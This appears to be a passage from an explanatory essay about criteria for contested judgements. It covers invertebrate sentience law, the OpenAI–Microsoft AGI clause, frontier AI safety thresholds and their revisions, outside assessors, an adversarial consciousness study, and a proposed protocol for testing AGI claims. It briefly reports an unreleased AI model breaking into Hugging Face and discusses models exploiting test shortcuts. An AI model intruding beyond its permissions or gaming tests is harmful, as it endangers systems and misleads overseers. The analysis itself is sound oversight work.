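*Sentience in decapod crustaceans* describes meeting five criteria as "strong evidence" for true crabs, but *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* describes it as "substantial evidence" for squid. The inconsistent wording is a slip that probably has no consequences, but readers can spot it easily only because the team published its scale.

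Low totals mostly reflect a lack of research. According to *Invertebrate sentience and sustainable seafood*, the team found no clear evidence that any of these animals failed a criterion, and scientists have barely studied shrimps. The team therefore recommended protecting all cephalopods and decapods instead of only the well-studied ones. This avoids penalizing nautiluses for a lack of research, because the decision to protect them rested on evidence about their relatives. But it also means that no total, however low, could have excluded a cephalopod or decapod.

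In November 2021 the government announced that it would extend protection to both groups (LSE, *Animal welfare protection for octopuses*), and the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act followed in April 2022. The Act set up a committee that reports on whether ministers have considered the welfare of sentient animals when making policy, and ministers must reply to Parliament. It bans nothing, and the government said that fishing and restaurants could carry on as before. The review had also recommended adding these animals to the Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes it a crime to cause unnecessary suffering but covered only vertebrates. The government had the same evidence for both measures, but in 2022 it adopted only the one that put no new restrictions on fishing and restaurants.

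Applying the criteria consistently is harder with insects. Flies and cockroaches meet more of the criteria than crabs do, yet the 2022 Act leaves them out. *Defending and refining the Birch et al. (2021) precautionary framework* argues that explicit criteria may be most useful for animals like these, which people find disgusting or have economic reasons to ignore. Because farmers kill insects in enormous numbers, protecting them could be far more expensive than protecting crabs. A government might fairly demand more evidence before acting for that reason, but it couldn't fairly treat the six criteria a fly meets as weaker evidence than the five a crab meets.

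### Who decides that AGI has arrived?

Unlike ministers considering whether crabs feel pain, OpenAI and Microsoft both stood to gain or lose a lot from a decision about whether AGI had been achieved. Microsoft began investing in OpenAI in 2019 in return for rights to its technology, but those rights covered only technology that predated AGI. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*, OpenAI's board could end Microsoft's access by determining that OpenAI had achieved AGI. The definition of AGI was the one in OpenAI's charter.

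In 2023, when Microsoft invested another $10 billion, the two companies reportedly added a second trigger called "Sufficient AGI". OpenAI would reach it when its board decided that its AI could earn the maximum profits investors were entitled to. Microsoft's share of that maximum was $92 billion at the time, according to The Decoder. Willison (2026) quotes an earlier press report in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* that put the total for the first investors at about $100 billion and described the profit test as the definition of AGI itself. The companies never published the terms.

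The $100 billion test still required somebody to make a forecast, because the AI only had to be *capable* of earning that sum. This made the test less exact than it looks beside the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's charter. The Decoder reports that Microsoft had to approve the method. The test also measured earnings rather than general intelligence. A program that only discovered drugs might earn $100 billion, and a machine as versatile as a person might not if a rival sold a similar one for less.

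By mid-2025 the chief executives of OpenAI and Microsoft, Sam Altman and Satya Nadella, disagreed about how close AGI was. Altman suggested that it was in sight. Nadella dismissed such claims as benchmark-hacking and said the real test would be growth of 10% a year in the world economy. Each man's position suited his company, though that doesn't show that either was insincere. An early verdict that AGI had arrived would have freed OpenAI from its obligations, while Nadella's criterion would have preserved Microsoft's rights for as long as the economy grew at anything like its usual rate. One compromise they discussed was to replace AGI with "artificial superintelligence", which would have raised the threshold without making it any clearer.

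Microsoft reportedly feared that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Nolan, 2025, *As OpenAI restructures, Microsoft locks in long-term gains*). To address this, the companies agreed in October 2025 that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration (OpenAI, 2025). If the panel confirmed AGI, OpenAI would stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue, and Microsoft would lose its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last until 2032 whether or not AGI arrived, so less depended on the verdict than before.

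The panel could act only after OpenAI had declared AGI, so it could reject a premature claim but could do nothing if OpenAI declared AGI too late or never. The announcement also didn't say who would choose the experts or what evidence they would need. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process hadn't changed. Two months later they abandoned both, apparently before the panel had judged anything.

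| Agreement | What the main rights or payments depended on | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | AGI, as the charter defines it | OpenAI's board |
| 2023 (reported) | AI able to earn investors' maximum profits | OpenAI's board, by a method Microsoft approved |
| October 2025 | AGI for some rights, dates for others | OpenAI, then an expert panel |
| April 2026 | Dates only | Nobody needs to |

On 27 April 2026 OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft (2026) published the same terms. Microsoft keeps its licence to models and products through 2032, but other companies can now have one too. OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Neither company mentioned AGI or the panel in its statement, so Willison had to infer from the phrase about technology progress that the clause no longer applied. Brockman confirmed this in September. The companies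 also did not say what happened to the separate rights to research methods.

Under the October 2025 agreement, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel. By September 2026, just over four months after that clause ended, Brockman could speak of an AGI era and no one was required to check the claim.

This history is good evidence that two parties with opposite interests will struggle to use a vague criterion, even when both employ leading experts on the subject. It is weaker evidence about expert panels, because the panel in this case was never used. The companies solved their problem by replacing a criterion based on ability with a fixed date. A safety rule can't rely on a date, because nobody knows when a model will become able to help someone build a weapon.

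### Thresholds for dangerous models

The leading AI companies have instead published frameworks that name dangerous capabilities and the precautions each one requires. The company that wants to sell a model usually also decides whether the model has crossed a threshold.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, dating from September 2023, originally placed a model at the third of several safety levels if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines or textbooks, or if it showed a low level of autonomy. Anthropic made the wording more specific in October 2024. The main criterion became whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Low-level autonomy now led only to further checks. Anthropic called the new version more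 flexible and nuanced.

In May 2025, Anthropic applied the stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it hadn't established that it had. In one trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those who used the model scored 63% on average, against 25% for those who had only the internet. Applying the protections without proof makes sense because missing safeguards could lead to mass deaths, which is far worse than the nuisance of unnecessary ones.

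Eight days earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the third level's security requirement so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, complained that the company had quietly lowered a requirement just before announcing that it met it. He was right about the timing. Anthropic left the threshold for dangerous capability unchanged but reduced the security it had to provide once a model crossed it.

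A bigger change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more powerful models unless it had adequate safeguards. It argued that stopping by itself would do little good if less careful rivals carried on. It also admitted that its tests were often inconclusive, because a model could do too well for the company to call it safe but still do nothing that proved it dangerous.

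Google DeepMind tries to address that uncertainty by setting an early-warning score below the level it considers dangerous. In 2025 Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the early-warning score for cyberattacks, and the company judged that the model was still below the dangerous level. An early-warning score will produce many false alarms, but a false alarm leads only to some extra testing.

### OpenAI's Critical threshold

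OpenAI (2023) published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December. Under the framework, OpenAI rated models as low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion and autonomy. The company could release a model only if its rating after safeguards was medium or below. If the rating was still critical, the company had to stop developing the model.

OpenAI rewrote these rules, its *Preparedness Framework*, in April 2025. Under the new version, a model at the High threshold can be released once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A model at the Critical threshold also needs such safeguards during development, but the rules don't forbid its release. An internal group of OpenAI leaders advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient.

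The rewrite also removed persuasion. Under the old version, a model reached Critical if it could persuade almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. OpenAI said persuasion didn't fit its definition of severe harm, a reason the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found unconvincing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. OpenAI had rated none of its models above medium for persuasion, so none had reached the threshold it removed. But OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a risk, along with cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control. The European Union's code of practice for AI companies names the same four risks, so outside rules may have led OpenAI to restore the category.

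Another change let OpenAI relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that the company would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall danger. If criminals can already get a dangerous model elsewhere, withholding a similar one prevents less harm, so a company can reasonably set a higher threshold for withholding it. But every company can reason this way about its rivals. Anthropic made much the same argument in 2026, and if two rivals each relax their rules because of the other, both may end up with weaker rules than either wanted.

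Critics also disagreed with OpenAI about the new thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High threshold for cybersecurity vague. That threshold required a model to automate attacks, but a model might give human hackers enormous help long before it could do that. The paper also said the Critical threshold looked "extremely high".

A model reached the High level of cybersecurity risk within a year and a half. In one of OpenAI's tests, a capture-the-flag exercise, a model tries to break into practice systems. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that GPT-5 scored 27% in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. OpenAI then began to plan as if every new model might reach the High level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced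 that, after a few days of internal tests on Astra, the company could not rule out the Critical level.

Eleven days later OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again because models were nearing its limits. By then another of its unreleased models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out a plan to limit access to Astra's most advanced hacking abilities, at first to a group of testers. The company released Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) states that Astra meets the Critical threshold because, with the right tools, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step guidance. It adds that OpenAI had greatly strengthened its protections against harmful use.

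OpenAI applied this threshold and ruled that its own model, Astra, had crossed it, though an interested judge might have been expected to avoid that ruling. The ruling wasn't entirely against the company's interest, since it also advertised how capable Astra was. OpenAI hadn't moved the threshold to get Astra past it, but it had changed the consequence of crossing it. Under the 2023 rules, it could have released Astra only if safeguards had brought the model's rating down to medium, whereas under the 2025 rules it had to find its own safeguards sufficient. OpenAI made that change 16 months before it had a Critical model, so Astra can't have been the reason. But outsiders have much less to check than they would have had under the old rules.

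Anthropic's changes in May 2025 followed the same pattern. In both cases the company kept its description of the dangerous ability but made it easier to go ahead with a model that had it. Someone who watched only the criterion would have missed both changes.

### What outside assessors can publish

In autumn 2026 both companies let outsiders examine them more closely. On 15 October Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, would have access similar to employees'. The company compared them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

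In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study or test AI systems. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Unlike the AGI panel, these assessors can start looking without waiting for the company to declare anything. But the panel's verdict would have been binding, whereas the companies still decide for themselves whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether to release it. The assessors' influence comes from what they can tell the public and when. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might be Critical, so a month's delay would have held back an assessor's report until after the launch.

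## How could both sides be held to one criterion for generality?

The assessors who now examine AI companies from the inside can publish what they find, but sceptics and enthusiasts can both reject the findings by saying that the tests were wrong. *Adversarial collaboration* tries to prevent this by having opponents design a study together and state beforehand which results would count against each of them. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman pioneered the method out of frustration with debates in which scholars talked past each other. *Bioethics and the value of disagreement* lists four steps: the opponents work out exactly where they disagree, agree on what evidence would settle the matter, gather that evidence together, and publish it jointly whichever side it favours.

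### A contest between two theories of consciousness

In 2018 a group of neuroscientists, later called the Cogitate Consortium, began planning a test of two competing theories of consciousness. Stanislas Dehaene's *global neuronal workspace theory* holds that people become conscious of something when a network that includes the front of the brain broadcasts information about it to the rest of the brain. Giulio Tononi's *integrated information theory* holds that consciousness is a network's ability to influence itself as a unified whole. Its advocates expect to find such a network mainly at the back of the brain.

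Advocates of both theories endorsed the predictions and the plan, which Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues (2023) published as *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions of global neuronal workspace*. The protocol sorted possible results in advance into successes, failures, and failures that might be due to the methods. Researchers who backed neither theory collected and analysed the data. *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reported the results. The 256 participants, some of them epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains, looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each.

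| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | At the front as well as the back | Best at the back, with the front adding nothing | Both areas revealed whether it was a face or an object, but the front revealed little or nothing about which way a face was turned |
| What happens while a picture stays in view? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it vanishes | Activity at the back for as long as it is there | None of 655 electrodes at the front showed the predicted bursts, while 25 of 657 at the back tracked how long the picture lasted |
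| Which areas synchronise? | The front, briefly, with areas that respond to faces or objects | Early visual areas with those same areas, throughout | The planned measure supported neither theory |

For workspace theory, the consortium considered the missing second burst the most serious failure. The equipment probably didn't cause this result, since the front of the brain responded strongly when the same pictures appeared, and visual areas responded when they vanished. For integrated information theory, the most serious failure was the lack of lasting synchrony. This result was less certain, because only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 at the front.

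Neither side gave up its theory. In a reply published with the paper, the advocates of integrated information theory counted their first two predictions as confirmed and said the third had quite possibly failed because there were too few electrodes, which is a reasonable defence. They also suggested that the synchrony might occur at lower frequencies than they had predicted, but this changed the prediction after the result was known. The study did find some synchrony at low frequencies, but it was brief and mostly reflected the brain's ordinary response to a new picture. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to test both theories in mice and non-human primates, which may show whether the shortage of electrodes mattered.

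*GNW theoretical framework and the 'Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace'* defends the other theory, pointing out that the first burst appeared as predicted. It also objects that every picture was clearly visible, so the study couldn't test the theory's central claims about the difference between conscious and unconscious processing. This is true, and Melloni and colleagues had planned a second experiment to address this. But Dehaene had endorsed the first experiment knowing that people would see the pictures, so the objection doesn't explain away the missing second burst.

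In a lecture the following year, Dehaene (2026) still taught that the front of the brain encodes what a person consciously sees. He cited neurons there that switch on and off as an ambiguous image seems to change direction. The Cogitate study didn't record single neurons, so it had not addressed this evidence.

### What had the opponents agreed to?

The advocates had agreed on what would count as a failed prediction, but not on what they would give up if one failed. Ferrante and colleagues foresaw that a theorist could change the claim about where consciousness arises in the brain and keep the rest of the theory. They gave no verdict and invited readers to weigh the evidence.

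The agreement also didn't bind anyone who hadn't joined it. Zimmer (2025) reported in *The New York Times* that the neuroscientist Hakwan Lau, who has a theory of his own, reviewed the paper and doubted that it tested either theory meaningfully. Lau then helped write an open letter, signed by 124 experts, that called integrated information theory pseudoscience. Another neuroscientist, Anil Seth, admired the study but said the best one could hope for was that "other people may change their minds".

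Evidence from other adversarial collaborations supports Seth. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) questioned 29 researchers from 13 such projects. About 34% reported that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and 41% said it was complicated. Nobody said the results had favoured their opponent, and Isch and colleagues knew of no case in which one side admitted thorough defeat. These figures may make the projects look more successful than they are, because only people who had finished or nearly finished a project replied. Still, 27 of the 29 would do it again. One said that everyone had to agree beforehand on what a good study looked like, instead of arguing afterwards about data that only one side had collected.

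A bet on the same subject did end in a concession. In 1998 the neuroscientist Christof Koch bet the philosopher David Chalmers that researchers would find the seat of consciousness in the brain within 25 years. Koch conceded in 2023, and Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* reports that the Cogitate results supported the concession. Koch also advocated integrated information theory in the contest. The bet's terms set what he would owe and when, but he never had to say what would make him give up the theory.

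An agreement can commit people to saying something specific in public if a specific result occurs, though it can't force them to change their minds. A protocol for judging AI should therefore specify what each side will concede as precisely as it specifies the test.

### A protocol for one claim

Suppose an enthusiast and a sceptic disagree about whether OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is generally intelligent. They could agree on the following eight steps before anyone runs a test. The details are invented, and another pair might choose different ones.

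1. State the exact claim. Here it is that the version of Astra released on 3 September 2026 can do at least 80% of the mental tasks that most adults can do at a computer, even when the details are new. This is close to Shane Legg's "minimal AGI", but with a percentage that a test can estimate.
2. Draw the tasks from a stated population. A representative sample of adults keep diaries of what they do at a computer, and a neutral organiser sorts the entries into kinds. A random draw picks ten kinds. Writers then produce one new task of each kind, with unfamiliar documents and rules, and keep it secret until the verdict.
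3. Fix the harness, the budget and the number of attempts. OpenAI submits one harness before the draw. It may preserve the model's own notes and reasoning, but it may not contain advice about particular tasks. Each task has a time limit and a spending limit. Only the first attempt counts, but the organiser also publishes two more to show how reliable the system is.
4. Test people under the same conditions. A hundred adults attempt each task with the same instructions, time and tools, and the standard for success is the one that 90 of them reach. A second group attempts all ten tasks.
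5. List the known shortcuts, with a control for each.
6. Set the pass rule, which here is success on at least eight of the ten tasks.
7. Name the judges. Each side picks one, and those two pick a third to settle disagreements. They mark the answers without knowing which came from people.
8. Write down what each side will concede on each outcome, and sign it.

The diaries in the second step matter because the choice of tasks largely determines the score. Burden distinguishes between sampling each kind of task according to how common it is and deliberately favouring the important kinds. Either can be sensible, but the opponents have to choose one before they know which kinds the machine does well. The tasks also can't be reused, because running them on a company's model may reveal them to the company.

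The table gives some controls for the fifth step.

| Shortcut | Control |
|---|---|
| The model remembers a similar task from its training | It also attempts a twin of the task in which one changed rule makes the familiar answer wrong |
| The harness does most of the work | An older, weaker model attempts the task with the same harness |
| The files give the answer away | The model attempts a copy with the essential information removed |
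| The judges are impressed by fluent writing | They mark against a checklist written before the draw |

A model that still answers correctly without the essential information must be getting the answer some other way. If a control exposes such a shortcut, success on that task doesn't count as evidence of generality.

The test should also be fair to the machine, which might fail a task only because it can't open a file. Each task should begin with a simple exercise in the same format, and if the machine fails it, the organiser should replace the task. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) takes a similar precaution. Each of its tests includes an awkward teammate but also has a version without one. A model's score includes only tasks that it can do alone, so it doesn't lose marks for bad teamwork when it can't do the underlying work.

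### What does eight in ten prove?

Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of succeeding on each task, and that success on one task doesn't affect the chance of success on another. Its probability of passing is

45*p*^8(1 − *p*)^2 + 10*p*^9(1 − *p*) + *p*^10

The three terms are the probabilities of exactly eight, nine and ten successes. A system can fail two of the ten tasks in 45 ways, one in 10 ways, and none in one way. If it succeeds half the time, all 1,024 patterns of success and failure are equally likely, and 45 + 10 + 1 = 56 of them are passes, so its chance of passing is about 5%. A system that succeeds on 80% of such tasks has a 68% chance of passing, and one that succeeds on 90% has a 93% chance.

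These figures depend on the tasks being independent. Suppose instead that the ten tasks form five pairs, and that a system that can do one task in a pair can always do the other. The test then amounts to five tasks, and the system must do four of them. In the extreme case, a single trick solves all ten.

| Success on each task | Passes if the tasks are independent | Passes if they form five pairs | Passes if one trick solves all ten |
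|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 19% | 50% |
| 80% | 68% | 74% | 80% |
| 90% | 93% | 92% | 90% |

If the ten tasks are independent, a system with a 90% chance of success on each is about 17 times as likely to pass as one with a 50% chance. If the tasks form five pairs that succeed or fail together, it is only about 5 times as likely to pass, and if all ten depend on a single trick, it is less than twice as likely. Drawing ten different kinds of task reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because success on several of them may depend on one skill, such as keeping track of a long document.

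The number of attempts matters just as much. A system that succeeds on half its attempts would do 87.5% of the tasks on average if it could try each one three times and count its best result, assuming the attempts were independent. It would then pass the test 88% of the time instead of 5%.

The same arithmetic shows why success should not mean doing better than the median person. A typical person would have a 50% chance of doing so on each task, and therefore about a 5% chance of passing the test, again if the results were independent. Most people would then fail to count as generally intelligent. Under the standard in the fourth step, someone with a 90% chance of success on each task would pass 93% of the time. The real share of people who pass would be somewhat lower, since some people are weaker than others at nearly everything.

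Testing the second human group would measure that share. The opponents should also test an older system that both sides agree is not generally intelligent. These results would give rough estimates of the hit rate and the false-pass rate, although a test that works well on people may still be unfair to a machine.

The opponents can then fill in the concessions.

| Outcome | What the enthusiast says | What the sceptic says |
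|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 successes | The claim has passed, but this doesn't show that Astra is conscious or can do skilled jobs | I accept that Astra is generally intelligent in the sense we agreed |
| 6 or 7 | I won't cite this result as support | I won't cite this result as support |
| 0 to 5 | I withdraw the claim for this version of Astra | The claim has failed, but a later version may try again with new tasks |
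| Fewer than 70% of people pass, or the older system passes | The test was faulty | The test was faulty |

A score of six or seven should have its own row because it barely distinguishes a system with a 50% success rate, which gets such a score 32% of the time, from one with an 80% success rate, which gets one 29% of the time. A score of five or less is about 19 times as likely from the system with the 50% rate.

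The choice of eight is arbitrary, but so are many useful thresholds. *Students' motives for restricting academic freedom*, another adversarial collaboration, pre-registered 20% as its benchmark for a worrying level of support for restrictions and called it "necessarily somewhat arbitrary". Using more tasks would give more certainty. With 100 independent tasks and a pass mark of 70, a system with a 50% chance of success on each task would pass about once in 25,000 tests, while a system with an 80% chance would pass more than 99% of the time.

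The opponents could also do without a pass mark. According to *Protocol for investigating the warping of spatial experience across the blind spot*, another set of consciousness experiments will compare theories by Bayesian methods, which give more credit to the theory that made the observed results more probable. If the enthusiast had predicted a 90% success rate and the sceptic 50%, eight successes out of ten would favour the enthusiast by about 4 to 1, and seven would favour the sceptic by about 2 to 1. This treats a near miss more sensibly than a pass mark does, but it doesn't settle when either side should concede.

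### When may anyone change the rules?

Somebody will eventually find a fault in the test, so the opponents also need a rule for amendments. A change should meet four conditions:

- The reason for it doesn't depend on who passed.
- The judges publish it with a date.
- It applies to people and earlier systems as well as to the system in dispute.
- The original verdict stays on record beside the new one.

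Suppose Astra scores eight, and the sceptic then discovers that two of the files contained the answers in hidden comments. This flaw would matter no matter who had passed, so the judges draw two replacement tasks, which Astra, the human group and the older system all attempt. If Astra fails both, the record includes both its passing score of eight under the original rules and its score of six after a dated correction.

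Suppose the sceptic says only that writing a letter of complaint, one of the ten tasks, never required intelligence. If the sceptic's only reason is that Astra wrote a good one, the judges should refuse to drop the task. The sceptic can propose leaving letters out of the next test, where the change would apply to everyone.

The rule also protects enthusiasts. If Astra scores five because the harness kept deleting its notes, the enthusiast can ask for a new harness and new tasks, and earlier systems get the same chance. The first score stays on record, as it did when the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for Astra.

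The Cogitate team made some of its changes more safely, before looking at the test data. For the two kinds of brain scan, it refined its methods on a third of the participants, added the refinements to the pre-registration as an amendment, and then tested the predictions on the other two thirds. Later, when the planned measure of synchrony supported neither theory, the team tried another, which favoured workspace theory. It labelled that analysis exploratory and still reported the original failure.

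### Would the protocol survive its critics?

Developers can train a model for any target they know about. The individual tasks here are secret, but a company could keep its own diaries and train the model on thousands of invented tasks of each kind, as companies apparently did with ARC's puzzles. Suppose this teaches a system to do 80% of the kinds perfectly but leaves it unable to do the rest. It would pass 68% of the time, as often as a system that succeeds at every kind of task 80% of the time. The two extra attempts would help to tell them apart, because the first system would fail the same tasks every time and the second usually wouldn't.

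Keeping some tasks private also helps. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* released 160 of its tasks and held back 80. A model that did much better on the public tasks would probably have trained on them. But both sets cover the same eight aspects of teamwork, so comparing scores wouldn't show whether a model had practised those aspects in general. Such practice isn't always cheating. If it enables Astra to do new tasks of nearly every kind in the diaries, the claim is true. But success after such practice gives less reason to expect success at other kinds of task, and a sceptic who cares about those should insist on a different claim at the start.

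Critics may also say that generality isn't a single property. Meertens and colleagues think it unfair to aim for "human-level" performance, because doing so assumes that humans and machines can be compared on one dimension. The protocol doesn't need that assumption, because its score is an average over a particular population of tasks. A different population, such as one that included cooking, would give a different average. A pass therefore supports only the claim in the first step, and the judges should also publish the results for each kind of task.

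Burden points out that tasks can be combined without limit, for example by solving an equation through Latin poetry, and that the number of tests needed to cover them all grows exponentially with the number of ways they can vary. Testing a random sample of tasks avoids part of this problem, just as a pollster can estimate public opinion without asking everyone. But the sample will miss rare failures, so passing would be poor evidence that a system is safe.

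The opponents might also agree on a test neither cares about. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness* warns that an experiment may test something peripheral if every theory has to make a prediction about it. An enthusiast and a sceptic might similarly settle on tasks that are easy to mark. The random draw makes this harder, but it also gives the judges some messy tasks.

New systems will reveal flaws in the criterion that nobody foresaw. The amendment rule allows for this, but an undeserved result may stand until someone finds the flaw. Both sides have to accept that risk in advance, the sceptic for an undeserved pass and the enthusiast for an undeserved failure.

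Speed is a bigger practical problem. *Methodological issues in consciousness research* argues that contests like Cogitate take years, cost a great deal, and may still not eliminate any theories, because scientists normally revise a theory when new evidence appears. Cogitate took seven years from its first meeting to publication, but Astra nearly solved ARC-AGI-3 about six months after its launch. Opponents in AI would therefore need to agree on the rules once and reuse them with new tasks, instead of negotiating again for each model.

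### Which steps has anyone tried?

People have tried most of the steps separately, though not always on AI.

| Step | What people have done | What remains a proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim and pass rule | Marcus and Brundage agreed that eight of their ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality | A claim about a share of all tasks |
| Random draw | Marcus and Brundage chose their tasks by hand | Drawing from diaries |
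| Secret tasks | ARC and *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* keep some tasks private | Keeping the tasks from the company during the test |
| Fixed harness and attempts | ARC used a standard harness, and the teammate benchmark runs each test three times | One spending limit for people and machines |
| Human comparison | Children played the same Animal-AI games as the programs | The same people attempting a broad set of everyday tasks |
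| Controls for shortcuts | Pfungst used blind trials, and Jones and Bergen included ELIZA | A control for every known shortcut in one test of generality |
| Independent judges | Neutral researchers analysed the Cogitate data | Judges whose verdict binds both sides |
| Signed concessions | Koch conceded a bet | Sceptics and enthusiasts signing public statements for every outcome |
| Amendment rule | Cogitate and ARC each followed parts of it | Retesting people and earlier systems after each change |

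An enthusiast and a sceptic could write their concessions this week with almost no effort, and would find out whether they disagree about what Astra can do or only about what to call it.
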